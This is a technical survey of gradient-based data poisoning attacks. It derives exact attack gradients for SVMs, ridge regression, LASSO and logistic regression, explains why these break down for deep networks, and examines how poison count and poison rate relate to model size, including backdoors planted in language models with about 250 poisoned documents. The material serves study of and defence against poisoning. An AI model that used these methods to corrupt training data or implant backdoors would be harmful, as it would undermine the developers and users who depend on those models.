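# Gradient-based data poisoning: from convex classifiers to deep networks, and how vulnerability changes with model size

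## Poisoning as an optimisation problem, and what it means for one model to be more vulnerable

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or changes training examples so that the machine-learning model trained on them behaves as the attacker wants. This is possible because developers take much of their data from people they do not know. Language models learn from text on the public web, and some online services retrain on corrections from users. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of PDFRate, which detects malicious PDF files and lets users dispute its classifications. A user who keeps sending false corrections could gradually degrade its accuracy.

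Some poisoning is crude, such as giving wrong labels to examples picked at random. In gradient-based poisoning, the attacker computes how the trained model would change if a training example changed slightly, then alters the example in the direction that does the most harm. The earliest attacks of this kind worked only on simple classifiers, but later ones work on deep neural networks. It is less clear whether deep and large models are easier or harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that larger models train on more clean data, which could dilute the poison, but also need fewer examples to learn something, which could make them easier to poison.

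### Training as loss minimisation

A model is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which we write as a vector w. A loss function measures how badly the model predicts the label y of an input x, and training searches for the w that minimises the loss over the training set. Most methods use the gradient, the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to each parameter. The gradient points in the direction where the loss rises fastest, so these methods move w a small step in the opposite direction, recompute the gradient and repeat.

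A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes with the boundary that has the widest margin. A linear SVM uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y⟨w, x⟩), where x is the input, w is the vector of weights and y is the label, +1 or −1. This loss is zero for examples that are on the correct side of the boundary and far enough from it. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of the input's features into a probability, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the correct label. A deep network passes the input through many layers of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions, and its parameters are the weights of all the layers.

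The losses of the SVM and of logistic regression are convex, which means that a straight line between any two points on the graph of the loss never dips below the graph. Any point where the gradient of a convex loss is zero is therefore a global minimum, and it makes little difference how the learner got there. A deep network's loss is not convex, so the parameters at the end of training depend on the random starting point, the order of the data and when training stops, which in practice is often before the gradient reaches zero.

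### The attacker's problem

The attacker wants the best poison, but its effect shows only after the learner has trained on it. One optimisation therefore sits inside another, which makes this a bilevel problem. For an attacker who wants as many errors as possible, it reads:

maximise L(D_val, w*) over the poison data D_p in Φ,

where w* minimises L_train(D_clean ∪ D_p, w) over w.

D_val is a set of clean validation examples on which the attacker measures the damage. Φ is the set of poison data that the attacker is able or willing to use, for example images whose pixel values stay in the valid range. D_val contains no poison, so the poison affects the measured damage only through w*, the parameters the learner reaches after training on the clean and poison data together.

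Muñoz-González and colleagues simplify the task by optimising one poison point x_c at a time and keeping its label fixed. They copy a training example, give it a wrong label and train the model with it. They then compute the attack gradient, which is the derivative of the validation loss with respect to x_c, move x_c a step along it, return x_c to Φ if it has left, and retrain. They repeat this until the validation loss stops rising. Without a gradient, an attacker would have to change each feature of x_c slightly and retrain each time, which takes 784 training runs per step for a handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels.

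The chain rule splits the attack gradient into two terms:

dL/dx_c = ∂L/∂x_c + (dw*/dx_c)ᵀ ∇_w L(D_val, w*)

The term ∂L/∂x_c covers any direct dependence of the validation loss on the poison point. It is zero for most models, but can be nonzero in some SVMs, where predictions depend directly on individual training points. The factor ∇_w L is the gradient of the validation loss with respect to the model's parameters, which is easy to compute once the model is trained. The remaining factor, dw*/dx_c, is the response of the trained model to the poison point, and Muñoz-González and colleagues call computing it the main difficulty. It has one entry for every pair of a parameter and an input feature. Their convolutional network, a type of deep network for images, had more than 450,000 parameters, so for a 784-pixel image the full table would hold over 350 million numbers. The larger obstacle is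 that each entry measures a change in the outcome of an entire training run.

A toy learner shows what the term means. The model is a single number w, and training minimises the sum of ½(w − x_i)² over N training numbers, one of which is the poison x_c. The minimum w* is the average, so dw*/dx_c = 1/N, and moving the poison by one unit moves the model by 1/N of a unit. If the validation loss is ½(w − v)² for some true value v, the attack gradient is (w* − v)/N, and the attacker should push x_c further towards the side on which the model already errs. Only Φ limits how far the attacker can push. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) note in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* that a single poison point can also, in some cases, change an undefended real classifier arbitrarily.

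For convex classifiers, the conditions that hold at the minimum give a formula for dw*/dx_c, the derivative of the trained weights with respect to the poisoning point. Deep networks need another method, usually differentiating through the training steps.

### Three goals, and a measure of success for each

Attackers can have objectives other than general damage. In the survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) divide attacks into three kinds and write each as a bilevel problem. Only the attacker's half of the problem differs between the three.

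The problem above describes an indiscriminate attack, which is meant to make the model worse on ordinary inputs in general. The attack succeeds to the extent that accuracy falls, or error rises, on clean test data that the attacker did not use to design the poison.

A targeted attack aims to change the model's output on one or a few chosen inputs without changing the rest. The attacker minimises the sum L(D_val, w*) + L(D_target, w*), where D_target holds the chosen inputs with the attacker's desired labels. The first term keeps the model accurate, so that nobody notices the attack, and the second produces the intended mistake. Experimenters repeat the attack on many targets and report the attack success rate, the share of cases in which the poisoned model does what the attacker wanted.

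In a backdoor attack the model misbehaves only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. The objective has the same form as for a targeted attack, except that the inputs in the second part carry the trigger. Here the attacker must also control the input at the time of use, but in return one backdoor can work on any number of inputs. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, define the success rate as an average:

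ASR = (1/n) Σ F(y_i, M(x_i))

The sum runs over n test inputs x_i that carry the trigger, M is the poisoned model, and F scores each output from 0 for failure to 1 for success, with intermediate scores for outputs such as text that is only partly toxic. Researchers also report performance on clean inputs, because a model that always gave the attacker's answer would have a success rate of 100%.

A claim that deep models are "vulnerable to poisoning" has to name the attacker's goal, because the same model can be vulnerable under one goal and robust under another. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, argue that deep networks have enough capacity to memorise poisoned samples without getting much worse on ordinary ones. If so, capacity helps an attacker who wants a backdoor but is of no obvious use to one who wants general damage. Cinà and colleagues found in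 2022 that it was still unclear whether indiscriminate attacks could seriously harm deep networks in practical settings, although backdoors in such networks were already well established.

### What a comparison holds fixed

Comparing the vulnerability of two models also requires specifying the attacker's budget. This is usually measured as the poison rate, the share of the training data that is poisoned, but it can also be measured as the poison count, the number of poisoned examples. The two measures are interchangeable for a single training set, but they can lead to opposite conclusions about which model is more vulnerable when the models' training sets differ in size.

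Suppose an attacker needs 50 poisoned examples to reach a 90% success rate against a small model trained on 10,000 examples, and 500 to reach the same rate against a large model trained on a million. The large model is more vulnerable if we measure poison as a share of the training data, since the attack needs 0.05% rather than 0.5%, but the small model is more vulnerable if we count poisoned examples. Which measure matters depends on the attacker. The count matters for someone who can edit a fixed number of web pages, while the share matters for someone who supplies a constant fraction of a company's user feedback.

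For the toy learner above, the rate is the right measure, because moving k poison points by δ each moves the average by kδ/N, so only the ratio k/N matters. Large language models do not seem to behave like averages. Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, with a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not. These 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The models therefore look about equally vulnerable by count, but by rate the largest is about twenty times easier to poison. Souly and colleagues tested only 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, so the true thresholds could still differ by a factor of up to 2.5.

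A fixed poisoning rate does not guarantee comparable results on image classifiers either. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) kept the rate at 1% while enlarging the training set from 500 images with 5 poisons to 50,000 images with 500. The success rate of one targeted attack, convex polytope, fell from 100% to 26%, while that of another, feature collision, rose from 46% to 78%. The two attacks were run on different networks with different fine-tuning procedures, so the comparison does not establish why their success rates moved in opposite directions.

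Larger models are usually trained on more clean data. In the invented case above, the large model had a hundred times more, so neither ranking shows the effect of size alone. One way to separate the two effects is to vary the amount of data while holding the model fixed. Souly and colleagues did this for their two smaller sizes, training them on half and on double the standard amount of text, and the attack worked about as well.

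The number of training steps also matters. In a further experiment, the same team resumed training an existing language model with 6.9 billion parameters and varied the share of poisoned samples in each batch, the group of examples used for one gradient step. When that share was higher, the model needed more poisoned samples to learn the backdoor. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data, in which case the sample count would be a proxy for the number of such steps. Continued training on clean data after the poisoning slowly weakened the backdoor.

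Finally, each step of a gradient-based attack requires training the model at least in part, so an attacker with a fixed computing budget can run fewer steps against a larger model. The poison is then less well optimised, and the larger model looks more robust for a reason unrelated to how it responds to poison.

### Weak attacks and robust models

The computing budget is one instance of a wider problem, which is that an experiment measures the damage done by one particular attack. The vulnerability of a model and its training procedure is the worst damage that any poison within the poisoning budget could do, so each attack gives only a lower bound on it. A successful attack proves that the model can be harmed at least that much. A failed attack gives a lower bound near zero, which could mean either that the model is robust or that the attack was poor.

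A network can appear robust to poisoning because the attack used to test it was weak. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) attacked an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. The attacker could alter 1,000 of the 40,000 training images, a poison rate of 2.5%. At that rate, the strongest earlier attack lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, while their attack, which differentiates through the whole training run, lowered it from 92% to 78%.

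Showing that a model is safe requires an upper bound on the harm that any poison within the budget can do. Steinhardt and colleagues computed approximate upper bounds for linear SVMs whose owner first removes outliers, and paired each with an attack that gives a lower bound. In telling handwritten ones from sevens, with an idealised outlier filter that uses the true centre of each class, no attack they tried pushed the error above 4%, even with poison equal to 30% of the clean data. The upper bound was 7%, which left a narrow range for the worst case. On film reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. Both tasks used the same type of learner, so the data can matter as much as the model. Their proof that the two bounds approach each other requires a convex loss, so it does not apply to deep networks.

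This problem is worse when comparing models. If an attack does more damage to a small model than to a large one, the gap reflects both any difference in the models' vulnerability and any difference in how well the attack works on each. This is a particular concern for gradient-based attacks, because dw*/dx_c is harder to compute accurately for a deep network than for a convex classifier, so the attack may be weakest on the largest models. Muñoz-González and colleagues found a convolutional network more resilient than logistic regression, but they called the result preliminary, and the network may have been harder to poison or the attack may have worked less well on it. Running the same code on both models does not distinguish between these explanations, because the code can be more effective against one model than the other. A fairer test would be to tune the attack separately for each model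 and check whether more computation or a more accurate gradient closes the gap.

A poisoning attack can also be weak because the attacker lacks access to the victim's model. The attacker then usually computes the poison on a surrogate model and hopes that it transfers. When Schwarzschild and colleagues tested three attacks on network designs other than the one used to craft the poison, success rates fell from between 69% and 92% to below 20% for all three. The victims were not necessarily less vulnerable than the surrogates, because the poison had been optimised for a different network.

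## The exact attack gradient for convex classifiers

For a convex learner, the attacker can calculate dw*/dx_c, which describes how the trained parameters change with the poison point, from a condition that holds at the end of training regardless of the path training took. The formula uses the current w*, so the attacker still has to train the model once per attack step, but not once per feature.

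### Differentiating the optimality condition

Let L_train(w, x_c) be the training loss as a function of the parameters and the poison point, with the clean data and the poison label y_c fixed. At the minimum, its gradient with respect to w is zero:

∇_w L_train(w*, x_c) = 0

If the attacker moves x_c and the learner retrains, w* moves as well, but the gradient at the new minimum is again zero. The left-hand side therefore stays constant as x_c changes, so its derivative with respect to x_c is zero. The poison point affects the left-hand side directly, because it appears in the loss, and indirectly, because it changes w*. The chain rule gives one term for each effect:

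∂²L_train/∂w∂x_c + H · dw*/dx_c = 0

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss with respect to the parameters, taken at w*. The mixed derivative ∂²L_train/∂w∂x_c is the rate at which moving x_c would push the training gradient away from zero if the parameters stayed put. The parameters have to move just enough to cancel that push, which gives

dw*/dx_c = −H⁻¹ ∂²L_train/∂w∂x_c

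The same push moves the parameters further in directions where the training loss is nearly flat than in directions where it curves steeply. For models whose validation loss does not depend directly on x_c, the attack gradient is then

dL/dx_c = −(∂²L_train/∂w∂x_c)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇_w L(D_val, w*)

The order of the multiplications determines how many linear systems the attacker must solve. Computing dw*/dx_c in full means solving one system for each feature of the poison point, or 784 systems for a small digit image. Muñoz-González and colleagues describe an order that requires only one. The attacker solves H v = ∇_w L(D_val, w*) for v, then multiplies the mixed derivatives by v to get the whole attack gradient.

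The derivation rests on three assumptions:

- **Smoothness.** The gradient of the training loss must itself be differentiable, both in w and in x_c. The hinge loss of the SVM has a kink, so it does not qualify without further work.
- **Full convergence.** The formula starts from a gradient of exactly zero. If training stops early, some gradient remains, and it changes with x_c in a way that the formula ignores.
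- **An invertible Hessian.** If H is not invertible, the loss has no curvature in some direction, and the equation does not determine how far w* moves that way. This happens in linear regression with more features than examples, where infinitely many weight vectors fit the data equally well.

Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, justify this step with the implicit function theorem. If the optimality conditions are continuously differentiable and their matrix of derivatives has full rank, then the trained model is a unique smooth function of the data set for data sets close to the current one.

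Convexity is not on the list, but it makes the result useful, because an attacker who trains a copy of the victim's model is then sure to reach the same training loss as the victim. An L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared weights to the loss, goes further. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, show that with a penalty of λ‖w‖² the Hessian of logistic regression is

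H = XᵀΓX + 2λI

where X holds the training inputs, one per row, and Γ is a diagonal matrix with no negative entries. The first part can never make the curvature negative, so the curvature is at least 2λ in every direction. The minimum is therefore unique and H is invertible, whatever data the attacker adds. Neural networks offer no such guarantee.

### A worked example with one weight

Ridge regression fits a linear model by minimising the squared error plus an L2 penalty. Take a model that predicts y = wx, with a single weight, no intercept and a penalty of 1:

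L_train = ½ Σ (w x_i − y_i)² + ½ w²

The clean training points are (1, 1) and (2, 2), which both lie on the line y = x. The attacker adds a poison point with x_c = 1 and y_c = −1. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

(w − 1) + 2(2w − 2) + (w + 1) + w = 7w − 4 = 0

so w* = 4/7, or about 0.57. Without the poison it would be 5/6, or about 0.83.

The Hessian is the derivative of 7w − 4, so H = 7. The poison point contributes x_c(w x_c − y_c) to the training gradient, and the derivative of that term with respect to x_c is 2w x_c − y_c, which equals 15/7 here. The response of the model is therefore

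dw*/dx_c = −(1/7)(15/7) = −15/49

Suppose the attacker measures the damage on one validation point, (1, 1), with the loss ½(w − 1)². Its derivative at w* is −3/7, and the attack gradient is (−3/7)(−15/49) = 45/343, or about 0.13. It is positive, so the attacker should increase x_c. At x_c = 2, retraining gives w* = 0.3, and the validation loss rises from about 0.092 to 0.245.

The rise is 0.153, but the gradient predicted 0.131 for a step of that length. The formula is exact only for an infinitesimal move, so attackers take small steps and recompute the gradient after each one.

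In this example, the trained weight is w* = (5 − x_c)/(6 + x_c²) for any position x_c of the poison point. The attacker's problem is not convex even though the learner's is, so the result of following the exact gradient at every step can depend on where the attacker starts. If x_c may range from −3 to 3, an attacker who starts at 1 moves right and ends at 3, with a validation loss of 0.376. An attacker who starts at −1 finds a negative gradient, moves left and ends at −3, with a loss of only 0.109.

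The penalty also limits what the attacker can do. With the poison back at x_c = 1, raising the penalty from 1 to 10 increases H to 16 and shrinks the response from −0.31 to −0.09. This also reduces accuracy, since even without poison the weight would be 0.33, far from the correct value of 1.

### Support vector machines

The formula does not apply directly to an SVM because the hinge loss has a kink and is linear, with no curvature, everywhere else. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) avoided the problem by differentiating another description of the trained model.

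An SVM minimises ½‖w‖² plus C times the sum of the hinge losses, where a larger C means weaker regularisation. The solution is always a weighted sum of training inputs, w = Σ α_i y_i x_i, in which each coefficient α_i lies between 0 and C. The output of the classifier for an input x is then

f(x) = Σ α_j y_j K(x_j, x) + b

where b is an offset and K(x_j, x) is, for a linear SVM, the inner product of the two inputs. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions extend the rule that the gradient is zero at a minimum to problems with constraints, such as the limits on α_i. For an SVM they require that Σ α_i y_i = 0, and they sort the training points into three sets:

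- Margin support vectors lie exactly on the margin, so y_i f(x_i) = 1. Their coefficients lie strictly between 0 and C.
- Error support vectors are inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary, so y_i f(x_i) < 1. Their coefficients equal C.
- Reserve points are on the correct side and beyond the margin, so y_i f(x_i) > 1. Their coefficients are 0, and they have no influence on the model.

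Suppose the attacker moves x_c by a tiny amount and no point changes sets. The coefficients of the error vectors stay at C and those of the reserve points stay at 0. Only b and the coefficients of the margin vectors can adjust, and they must do so in a way that keeps every margin vector exactly on the margin. Differentiating that requirement gives a linear system:

Q_ss (∂α_s/∂x_c) + y_s (∂b/∂x_c) = −α_c (∂Q_sc/∂x_c)

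y_sᵀ (∂α_s/∂x_c) = 0

Here Q_ij = y_i y_j K(x_i, x_j), the subscript s denotes the margin vectors, and α_c is the coefficient of the poison point. As with ridge regression, the attacker differentiates a condition that must stay true and solves for the resulting change in the parameters. Restricting the attack to SVMs also keeps the system small, with one unknown per margin vector plus one for b, regardless of the number of features.

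The system is valid only while the three sets keep their members. When a margin vector's coefficient reaches C, for instance, the coefficient stops changing and the point leaves the margin. Its equation no longer holds, and the remaining coefficients respond at a different rate. The trained model is a smooth function of x_c only between these membership changes. Calculating how far x_c can move before the next change is hard, so Biggio and colleagues used a small fixed step and updated the SVM solution after each step.

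The attack also fails if the poison point becomes a reserve point, because α_c is then 0 and the attack gradient vanishes. To avoid this, the attacker starts by copying an example from one class and giving it the label of the other, which puts the point well on the wrong side of the boundary.

Replacing the inner product with another kernel K lets an SVM draw curved boundaries, because the kernel acts as an inner product in a richer feature space. The learner's problem remains convex, and only the derivative of K with respect to x_c changes in the attack gradient. That derivative is x_i for the linear kernel and 2γK(x_i, x_c)(x_i − x_c) for the common kernel K = exp(−γ‖x_i − x_c‖²). The exact gradient therefore extends to non-linear classifiers. Biggio and colleagues' attack changes the input itself, which makes its poison easier for an attacker to use. According to them, earlier attacks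 on kernel methods could construct poison only in the richer space, which an attacker has no practical way to reach.

### One mislabelled digit

Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using linear SVMs that tell 7 from 1, 9 from 8, or 4 from 0. Each SVM had 100 training images. The attacker knew all of them and had 500 more for measuring the damage. A single poison image raised the test error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The mislabelled image the attack started from did much less harm than the optimised one, so most of the damage came from following the gradient.

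The final images look like blurred mixtures of the two digits. When the attack began with a 7 labelled as a 1, for example, the lower part of the 7 straightened until it resembled a 1.

In a later chapter, *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) explain that the single-image figures come from the best of five attempts with different starting images, so the result is less dramatic than it sounds. In a second experiment, which averaged over many runs without restarts, the attacker needed 4% to 6% of the training data to reach the same error. Results also varied widely between runs, which they attribute to the small data sets. The need for restarts fits the ridge example, where the starting point decided which maximum the attacker reached.

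The attacker in these experiments also chose the poison's label. Biggio and colleagues call this an important practical limitation, since people or other trusted sources often label the data. An attacker can send any email to a spam filter's users but cannot be sure how they will label it. The attack also produces only a list of feature values. For an image these are the pixels, but for an email the attacker must still find a real message with those values.

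### Learners that select features

Squared-error learners with other penalties lead to almost the same equations as ridge regression. *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2015) uses these equations to attack feature selection, which keeps only the most useful inputs. LASSO selects features by penalising the sum of the weights' absolute values, which drives many weights to exactly zero. The elastic net combines this penalty with the one used in ridge regression.

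The absolute value has a kink at zero, where its slope can take any value from −1 to 1. An attacker might therefore have to try many possible slopes for every zero weight. Xiao and colleagues observed that the optimality condition settles the matter: at the minimum, the slope of the penalty must cancel the slope of the squared error, which the attacker can calculate. For a model f(x) = wᵀx + b trained on n points, differentiating the conditions gives

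(Σ + λv)(∂w/∂x_c) + μ(∂b/∂x_c) = −M/n

μᵀ(∂w/∂x_c) + ∂b/∂x_c = −wᵀ/n

where Σ is the average of x_i x_iᵀ over the training inputs, μ is their mean, and M = x_c wᵀ + (f(x_c) − y_c)I. The only difference between the learners is v, which is the identity matrix for ridge regression, zero for LASSO and something in between for the elastic net. With a single weight and no intercept, M reduces to 2w x_c − y_c, the mixed derivative of the worked example.

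These equations include every feature, which is not strictly correct for LASSO. A weight that LASSO has set to zero normally stays at zero when the data change slightly, so an exact derivative would solve the system for only the selected features. That derivative would be valid only until a feature entered or left the selection, much as the SVM gradient is valid only until a point changes sets.

The experiments used a detector that identifies malicious PDF files from counts of 114 keywords. Each training set had 300 files, and the attacker added up to 75 more, or 20% of the enlarged set. With all 75 added, LASSO's error rose from 2% to about 20%, and the errors of ridge regression and the elastic net rose slightly less. Adding copies of training files with flipped labels increased error far less.

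The feature selection broke down sooner. With less than 5% poison, LASSO's top-ranked features overlapped with its original selection hardly more than a random set would. Ridge regression was more robust, and Xiao and colleagues suggest that this is because it spreads weight over more features, so each training point has less influence on the ranking. LASSO's preference for few features helps against random noise, but it made LASSO more vulnerable to this attack. A learner's response to poison can thus depend on its penalty, even when the data and the form of the model are the same.

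An attacker who did not know the training files, and computed the poison on other files from the same source, did about as much harm as one who did. This does not hold for every LASSO problem. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (2020) proves that some feature-selection problems are, with high probability, safe from an attacker who cannot see the data and highly vulnerable to one who can. These problems usually have one unstable feature that a few poison points can cause LASSO to select, and the attacker needs the actual training set to find it.

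Researchers have since developed more general methods for learners whose loss is not differentiable everywhere. In a regression example in *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026), the attacker changed the target values of 100 training points by at most 3% of their overall magnitude, which more than doubled the validation error.

### Changing the whole training set

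Mei and Zhu showed that all of these attacks are instances of one procedure. It applies to any learner with a convex, sufficiently regular objective, including learners with constrained parameters. The attacker replaces the learner's optimisation with its KKT conditions, differentiates them and follows the resulting gradient. The data must be continuous, so the method can adjust feature values or regression targets but not flip class labels.

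They also changed the attacker's objective. Their attacker may alter every training example, rather than only adding a few points. It minimises the distance between the trained model and the attacker's target model plus the size of the changes to the data, instead of maximising the error. In their experiments on classifiers, the attacker chose the target weights in advance.

One experiment used the Spambase collection of 4,601 emails and a logistic regression filter. The attacker wanted the filter to ignore the word "credit", a useful sign of spam. Setting that feature to zero in every email achieved this with a total change to the data of 390 on the experiment's scale, while the gradient-based attack needed 232. In a similar attack on an SVM that rates wines, the attacker made alcohol content appear to be the only feature that mattered, with a total change of 370, compared with 515 for a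 simpler method. These figures measure how efficiently the attacker can reach a chosen model, but not how much damage a small share of poisoned data could do, because the attacker could edit all of the data.

For ordinary linear regression, the attacker needs no gradient steps. The trained coefficients, (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy, are linear in the targets y, so Mei and Zhu could write the best attack as a formula. They applied it to records of how many days a Wisconsin lake was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. The number fell by about 0.1 days per year, and the attacker wanted to hide this decline. The best attack shifts every year's figure a little if the attacker minimises the sum of squared changes, but alters only the last year, by a large amount, if the attacker minimises the sum of absolute changes. Both attacks flatten the trend line, but an analyst who inspects extreme values would be much more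 likely to notice the second.

Logistic regression has no such formula for its weights, so the attacker has to retrain the model at every step. The formula for the attack gradient is still exact, and the model's penalty makes H invertible.

### Exact gradients and the best possible poison

For most of these learners, the attacker can compute an exact gradient but has no guarantee of finding the most harmful poison. Even for logistic regression, it remains hard to find that poison and prove that nothing worse exists. Costa and colleagues replaced the learner's training problem with its optimality condition, as in the derivation above, but searched for the global maximum instead of following the gradient. They rewrote the problem so that its only non-convex parts are products of two variables, and bounded the size of those variables. A general-purpose solver can then rule out whole regions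 of possible poison at once.

On eight data sets, this produced much tighter upper limits on the damage than a more direct formulation did in the same time. These limits serve the same purpose as the upper bounds Steinhardt and colleagues computed for SVMs. But a gap usually remained between the limit and the best attack found, and Costa and colleagues stress that certifying a global optimum is difficult. They report that Guedes-Ayala and colleagues (2025), in an earlier study of ridge regression, could do so only for toy examples.

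An attacker may not need bilevel optimisation to poison a linear classifier. In *The Hammer and the Nut*, Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021) proposed a heuristic that never trains the victim's model. It places each poison point where examples of one class are most densely packed and gives it the label of another class. A linear boundary cannot separate a small region inside a class from the examples around it, so the learner can fit the mislabelled points only by misclassifying many of their neighbours.

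To find the dense region, the attacker estimates the density of the class with a smooth function and follows its gradient upward. Each poison point is a weighted combination of a few real examples, so the attacker adjusts only the weights, which for a digit image means 15 numbers instead of 784. The attacker does not need to see the victim's training data.

Cinà and colleagues compared the heuristic with the SVM attack of 2012 and with a similar bilevel attack on logistic regression by Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*. The victims were linear classifiers for pairs of MNIST digits and for pairs of classes from CIFAR-10. The heuristic lowered accuracy about as much as the bilevel attacks, and sometimes more when regularisation was weak. The difference in computing time was large:

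| Victim and data | Poison points | Bilevel attack | Heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, digits 4 and 0 | 100 | 123 s | 11 s |
| Logistic regression, digits 4 and 0 | 100 | 261 s | 11 s |
| SVM, frogs and ships | 75 | 116 s | 7 s |
| Logistic regression, frogs and ships | 75 | 16,851 s | 9 s |

The times are for classifiers with C = 1 and poison equal to 20% of the training set. In the last case the bilevel attack took more than four and a half hours.

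If an attack that ignores the gradient can do more harm than one that follows it exactly, the exact-gradient attack was not finding the most harmful poison. It could have stopped at a poor local maximum, or done less damage because it optimised the points one at a time. It also maximises the validation loss rather than the number of errors. Using exact-gradient attacks to compare linear models with deep networks may therefore make the linear models look safer than they are.

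The heuristic's poison is easy to recognise because the points lie close together, near the centre of one class but labelled as another. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025), in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models*, built four filters around this pattern, and two of them removed all the poison from MNIST and CIFAR-10 data without discarding any clean examples. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) reports that many older attacks also fail against common anomaly filters unless the attacker designs the poison to evade them.

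## Why the exact gradient fails for deep networks

The formula for the attack gradient relies on a condition that holds at the minimum of the training loss, and it requires inverting the Hessian there. This is a problem for deep networks because their loss has many minima, their Hessian usually has no inverse, training stops before it reaches a minimum, and the Hessian is too large to store. More computing power does not remove the first three problems, because they are not purely computational. Attackers have good ways around the last one, which is.

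### Many minima

Even a network with two weights, u and v, has the first problem. It multiplies the input x by u and the result by v, so it predicts uvx. If the only training example is x = 1 with label 1, the loss is ½(uv − 1)². Every pair of weights with uv = 1 minimizes this loss, including (1, 1), (2, ½) and (−1, −1). The loss is not convex, because it is 0 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) but ½ at their midpoint, (0, 0).

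The starting point determines which minimum the learner reaches. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps u² − v² constant, so on the same data, a learner that starts at (½, ½) ends at (1, 1), while one that starts at about (1.94, 0) ends at (2, ½). The trained weights w* therefore depend on more than the data, and dw*/dx_c is undefined until the attacker also specifies how the learner trains.

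All the minima of this small network give the same predictions, so it doesn't matter which one training reaches. In larger networks, two models can fit the training set equally well and still disagree on other inputs, including those that determine the attacker's validation loss. Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues (2022) study bilevel problems of this kind in *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization*. The classical theory handles the ambiguity by assuming which minimum the learner reaches. Applied to poisoning, the optimistic version assumes the minimum that is best for the attacker, and the pessimistic version assumes the one that is worst. Vicol and colleagues point out that the algorithms in common use are not designed to find either. On a quadratic loss, for example, gradient descent ends at the minimum closest to its starting point.

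For an attacker who knows the starting weights and the order of the data, training again has only one possible outcome. But the attacker cannot identify it from the optimality condition, because the training gradient is zero at every minimum. The attacker has to follow the training process itself to find out which minimum the learner will reach.

### A Hessian with no inverse

The Hessian of the two-weight network has v² and u² on its diagonal and 2uv − 1 off the diagonal. At uv = 1 its determinant is u²v² − 1 = 0, so it has no inverse. The flat direction runs along the curve of minima, where v shrinks as u grows so that uv stays at 1.

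Suppose the attacker changes the label slightly, from 1 to t. Differentiating the two optimality conditions gives the same equation twice:

v (du/dt) + u (dv/dt) = 1

The left-hand side is the rate at which the product uv changes, so the prediction follows the label exactly. The equation does not determine how the change is split between u and v. Vicol and colleagues choose the smallest solution, which the pseudoinverse of H gives. At u = v = 1, this solution splits the change equally between the two weights. Retraining a larger network need not lead to the smallest solution.

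The derivation of the exact gradient requires positive curvature in every direction at the point where training ends. A convex loss with an L2 penalty guarantees this, but a non-convex loss can meet the condition too. For example, adding the penalty ½λ(u² + v²) to the two-weight network's loss, with λ between 0 and 1, leaves only two minima, at u = v = √(1 − λ) and u = v = −√(1 − λ). The determinant of H at each minimum is 4λ(1 − λ), which is positive, so H is invertible and the formula gives the exact response to a small change in the data.

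The formula then describes only how one minimum moves, for as long as that minimum exists. A victim who starts training from different weights may reach another minimum, which the poison can move differently. This cannot happen with a strongly convex loss, which has only one minimum.

### Training that stops early

The formula also assumes that training has fully converged. Even convex learners stop at a finite accuracy, and Muñoz-González and colleagues warn that a loose stopping rule can make their attack gradient imprecise. With a convex learner, the attacker can reduce this error by training for longer. But developers of deep networks often stop training early to save computing time or avoid overfitting, so an attacker who trains to full convergence computes the gradient for a different model from the victim's.

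Training to full convergence can also be very slow. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, trained a convolutional network with only 2,616 parameters for 500,000 steps. Another 500,000 steps still reduced the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12.

Away from a minimum, the Hessian can also have negative curvature. The determinant for the two-weight network is (1 − uv)(3uv − 1), which is negative if training stops at uv = 1.01, so the loss curves downwards in one direction. The attacker can still invert H, but the result no longer describes how a minimum moves. *Steering by Influence* (2026) treats this as normal for modern networks, whose training typically stops at weights where the loss is neither minimal nor stationary.

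### The size of the Hessian

For a model with p parameters, the Hessian has p² entries, and inverting it takes on the order of p³ operations. The convolutional network that Muñoz-González and colleagues attacked has 450,000 parameters, so its Hessian has about 2 × 10¹¹ entries, which take up about 800 gigabytes at four bytes each. The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has 10¹⁸ entries.

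As with convex learners, however, the attacker only has to solve one linear system, H v = ∇_w L(D_val, w*). The method of conjugate gradients does this by repeatedly multiplying H by a vector, and such a product does not require H itself:

H z ≈ [∇_w L_train(w + hz) − ∇_w L_train(w)] / h, for a small number h

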